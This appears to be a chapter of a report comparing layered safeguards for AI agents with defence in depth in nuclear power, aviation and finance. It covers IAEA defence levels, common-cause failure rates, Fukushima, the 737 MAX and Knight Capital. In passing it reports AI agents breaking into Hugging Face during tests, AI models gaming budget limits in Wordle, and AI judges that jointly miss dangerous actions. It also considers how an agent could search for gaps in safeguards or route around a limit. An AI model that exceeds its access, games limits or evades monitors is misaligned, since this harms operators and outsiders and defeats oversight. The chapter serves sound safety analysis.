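Undetected failures create an error in the opposite direction. Anthropic found its incidents months late and missed one at first, and Google's became public four months after it happened. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, far more than either had disclosed. Nobody knows which error is larger, so they may not cancel out.

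Operators could collect the missing numbers by planting tests, as they can with human reviewers, and counting how many the controls catch. OpenAI says it is adding tripwires and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. The results would give a catch rate for the probes, though not for a determined agent.

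## The record of layered protection in nuclear power, aviation and finance

Nuclear engineers have counted for decades how often their controls are tested and how often they fail, while operators of AI agents have only begun to do so. Aviation and finance also have long experience of layered protection, including some severe failures.

### Five levels of defence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety standards for nuclear plants. Early plant designs had three levels of defence. The present five levels first appeared in 1988, two years after the Chernobyl accident, according to *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017). The objectives and means in this table come from the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). The last column adds a rough counterpart for an AI agent.

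| Level | Objective | Main means | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high-quality construction and operation | Restricting what the agent can reach |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems | Monitoring and resource budgets |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | An action gate that blocks the harmful step |
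| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit the damage | Additional measures, accident management | Ending the run and revoking its credentials |
| 5 | Limit the effects of a large radioactive release | Off-site emergency response | Warning and helping the outsiders affected |

Each level takes effect when the one before it fails. Most safeguards that developers have built for AI agents belong to the first three levels. OpenAI had almost no safeguards at the fifth level when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

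The 1996 report calls the independence of the levels "a key element", and the IAEA's current design standard requires them to be independent as far as is practicable. Backups within a level also need to be independent of each other, so two backup pumps need separate power supplies. Full independence between levels is sometimes impossible. No later level can be relied on to contain the sudden rupture of a reactor vessel, so designers take several precautions to prevent it, such as careful choice of materials and regular inspection.

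The IAEA report also states that having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant while one is missing. The AI cybersecurity tests of 2026, by contrast, ran without one such element, misuse filters.

### How often nuclear equipment fails together

*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates beta factors for equipment in US nuclear plants. A beta factor is the share of failures that have a common cause. Engineers read failure reports and pick out events in which one cause damaged two or more duplicate components within a short period. They count a weakened component as a fraction of a failure. They combine the count for each type of equipment with a starting estimate based on all types.

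Emergency diesel generators show how the calculation works. Between 2006 and 2020 the records contain about 153.4 separate failures to start and one shared failure. The starting estimate carries the weight of another 22.9 failures, of which 0.47 were shared. For a pair of generators:

β = (1 + 0.47) / (154.4 + 22.9) ≈ 0.8%

The estimate rests on a single shared event in 15 years, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.1% to 2.2%.

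| Equipment, in pairs | Beta factor |
|---|---|
| Diesel generators that fail to take up their load | 0.6% |
| Diesel generators that fail to start | 0.8% |
| Diesel generators that fail while running | 1.4% |
| All types together | 2.1% |
| Service-water strainers plugged by environmental causes | 8.5% |
| Intake screens plugged by extreme conditions | 15.3% |

Intake screens keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. They have the highest common-cause failure value because neighbouring screens draw from the same river or sea, so one storm can block them all. Even in groups of four, 2.5% of these failures block every screen. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that starting estimates for environmental causes are two to three times the general ones.

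Pairs of AI judges fail together far more often than pairs of pumps or generators. Yang's two judges jointly missed 5.2% of dangerous actions, which gives a beta factor of about 46%, more than 20 times the general nuclear figure. The comparison is loose, because a generator failing to start is a different kind of failure from a judge failing to recognise a dangerous action. But using a beta factor of 2% for a pair of judges would badly underestimate how often both fail.

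### One flood at Fukushima

The 1996 report warned that a flood, fire or earthquake could impair several levels at once by causing an accident and disabling the equipment meant to control it. That happened at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011.

An earthquake cut the plant's connection to the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still produced heat, so the cooling systems needed power. The emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the site. The plant's owner had prepared it for a wave of about six metres.

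The water disabled power supplies that were supposed to back each other up. It flooded generators in basements and wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled them. Two air-cooled generators in another building stayed dry, but the electrical panels that connected them were under water. Batteries also failed at several reactors. The three reactors that had been running melted down over the following days.

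Another air-cooled generator, at Unit 6, kept working because it and its panels escaped the flood. It supplied enough power to keep Units 5 and 6 safe. Using a different generator design therefore helped only where the generator and everything connecting it to the pumps stayed dry.

The Onagawa plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami of similar height, but it stood on higher ground and shut down safely. Its main protection was its elevation, a conservative design choice made decades earlier at the first level of defence.

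Beta factors would have given little warning of Fukushima, because the US database counts shared failures within one reactor unit and the flood damaged several units at once. Ma and colleagues report plans for a limited study of failures across units. The IAEA revised its design standard in response to the accident, but its *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), written for small modular reactors, still concludes that plants need stronger independence between levels of defence. It also advises analysing harm for a whole site, because several small reactors in one place may be more vulnerable to a shared external cause.

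### A safeguard with one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier versions, which tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already climbing steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of its wings to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

Boeing treated the pilots as the backup in its safety analysis, assuming that they would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and correct it within seconds. But it had left MCAS, the software that could cause this movement, out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane repeatedly until it crashed. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

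One bad sensor reading weakened two layers of protection that had looked separate, the sensor and the pilots. It triggered MCAS, set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, so the pilots had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault amid several false alarms.

In the terms that Sterz and colleagues use for human oversight, the Lion Air crew lacked epistemic access, because nobody had told them about the software, and the Ethiopian crew lacked causal power. The Ethiopian crew had information that Boeing issued after the first crash, and they switched off the motor that moved the tail. But by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. A third crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had saved the same Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash.

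Boeing fixed MCAS mainly by limiting when and how far the safeguard can act. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and stays off if they differ too much. It acts only once for each high reading, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the control column. These changes amount to a form of verification, an action budget and a restriction, and they address the argument that each added layer can itself go wrong.

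### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The closest industrial case to a runaway AI agent occurred at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software began sending unintended orders faster than any person could. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

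The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the servers. It had counted the shares already traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight Capital installed new code that reused the activation signal of an old function. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, the signal activated the old function on that server, and it sent orders with no check to determine when it should stop.

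The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales, and lost more than $460 million. Every kind of layer was missing or incomplete:

| Layer | What Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Search-space restriction | A plan to delete the old function | It stayed on one server, and no second person checked |
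| Verification | Checks on orders before they reached the router | Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Resource budget | A $2 million limit on the account where the positions gathered | No automatic stop enforced it |
| Human oversight | Automated emails and a screen showing positions | Staff did not act on the emails, and the screen gave no alerts and did not show the limits |

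The first email arrived at about 8:01 a.m., and 96 more followed before trading began at 9:30. Each mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Like the alert at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, they arrived early enough for people to act but did not lead anyone to stop the system.

Staff then made the problem worse. While the router was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated the old function there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If the router traded at an even pace, disconnecting it after five minutes would have prevented almost 90% of the trades.

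Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the gaps in its safeguards. In October 2011 one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it repaired one flaw in its package server and restarted the evaluation.

The router only repeated an error. An automatic limit would probably have contained it, because it did not learn, pursue a score or look for ways round a limit. At the average pace, the unwanted positions would have reached $2 million in about a second. An agent under optimisation pressure might have responded to the same limit by trading through another account.

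### Limits enforced from outside

The rule that Knight broke requires a form of resource budget. The SEC adopted it in 2010, and it applied to Knight from July 2011. Brokers must block orders before they reach the market if the orders would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit, or if they appear erroneous or duplicated. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades.

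A firm-wide limit prevents many small accounts from adding up to a large loss, but the broker runs its own checks. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, after a review that mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The staff did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Exchanges run market circuit breakers, which no trading firm can switch off. US regulators introduced them after the stock market crash of October 1987. Under current rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index pauses all trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Exchanges paused trading four times in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

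These limits protect the market better than they protect a single firm. Knight was buying some shares and selling others, so the index did not fall far enough to trigger a halt. Separate limits on individual shares can catch more errors of this kind, but a firm can still lose a lot of money while each price stays within its permitted range.

A badly chosen limit can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to control. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four days before regulators suspended it. Many analysts thought investors had hurried to sell before the next halt. Tight budgets had a similar effect on the AI models that played Wordle.

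### What the accident rates show

Shared failures in US nuclear plants have become much rarer. Ma and colleagues give these counts:

| Period | Shared failures per year | Complete shared failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

A complete failure fully disables every duplicate in the group at about the same time. The general beta factor for pairs, which is the fraction of component failures that have a shared cause, halved from about 4% in data from 1991 to 2005 to about 2% in data from 1997 to 2015, so shared failures fell faster than failures overall.

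Additional layers may not be the main reason for the safety record. Ma and Kvarfordt classify each event by the kind of defence that could prevent it. Changes to maintenance rank first, ahead of diversity of equipment or procedures. For an AI operator, the equivalent of maintenance would be routine work such as testing network barriers and checking that alerts reach someone.

Flying has also become much safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. Layered protection, such as systems that warn pilots of nearby aircraft or rising ground, contributed, as did more reliable engines and better training. It is unclear from the overall rate how much each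 contributed.

Individual accidents give more direct evidence that a later layer can limit the harm when earlier ones fail. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The Chernobyl reactor had no comparable building, and its explosion in 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. However, the Chernobyl accident was also far more violent than the one at Three Mile Island.

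Even the nuclear record is too short to confirm the lowest failure rates that designers calculate. Nuclear power has accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five reactors have suffered severe core damage. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, though most of these reactors predate current targets. The IAEA's target for newer designs is about one per 100,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 300,000 reactor-years without such an accident, or about 700 years for a fleet of today's size.

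### How far the comparison holds

Nuclear and aviation engineers can learn from old failures because their equipment changes slowly. The NRC updates its estimates every five years using 15 years of data, whereas an AI operator may replace its agent's model several times in a year. Ma and colleagues warn that as shared failures become rarer, too little evidence remains to estimate how often they will occur.

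The nuclear data are also least informative about software, the part of a plant most like an AI safeguard. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, had to adapt the usual method for digital controls. Ma and colleagues distinguish duplicate programs that fail together from a single digital fault that disables several different functions. They recommend modelling the second kind explicitly as a dependency, because a beta factor for duplicate parts would not capture it. OpenAI's package server was a dependency of this kind.

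Regulators can require safeguards, investigate accidents and make companies share what they learn, but their independence has limits. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and Knight's chief executive certified the firm's controls five months before they failed. AI developers have had even more freedom to decide which safeguards to use in their own tests.

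The largest difference between a flood and an autonomous AI system is that the AI system can search for gaps in the defences. The fraction of failures that have a shared cause (the beta factor), when measured on pumps, therefore can't predict how layered safeguards will perform under optimisation pressure.

Security work is a closer comparison for autonomous AI systems because it involves people who search for weaknesses. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that the fences, sensors and walls around a nuclear site are not independent layers, because detecting or delaying an intruder helps only if guards respond. Many AI monitors also depend on people to respond.

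Computer intruders resemble a searching agent even more closely, because they can try thousands of approaches and reuse whatever works. But computer security has no public record of failures as consistent as the NRC's, and companies seldom report how many attacks their defences stopped.

Airport security shows the value of testing with a simulated adversary. In covert tests reported in 2015, US government agents carried mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The number of weapons that screeners found on ordinary passengers could not have revealed this miss rate.

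Aviation also shows how a barrier against one adversary can help another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used that door to lock out the captain and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. Many airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times, although some later dropped the rule.
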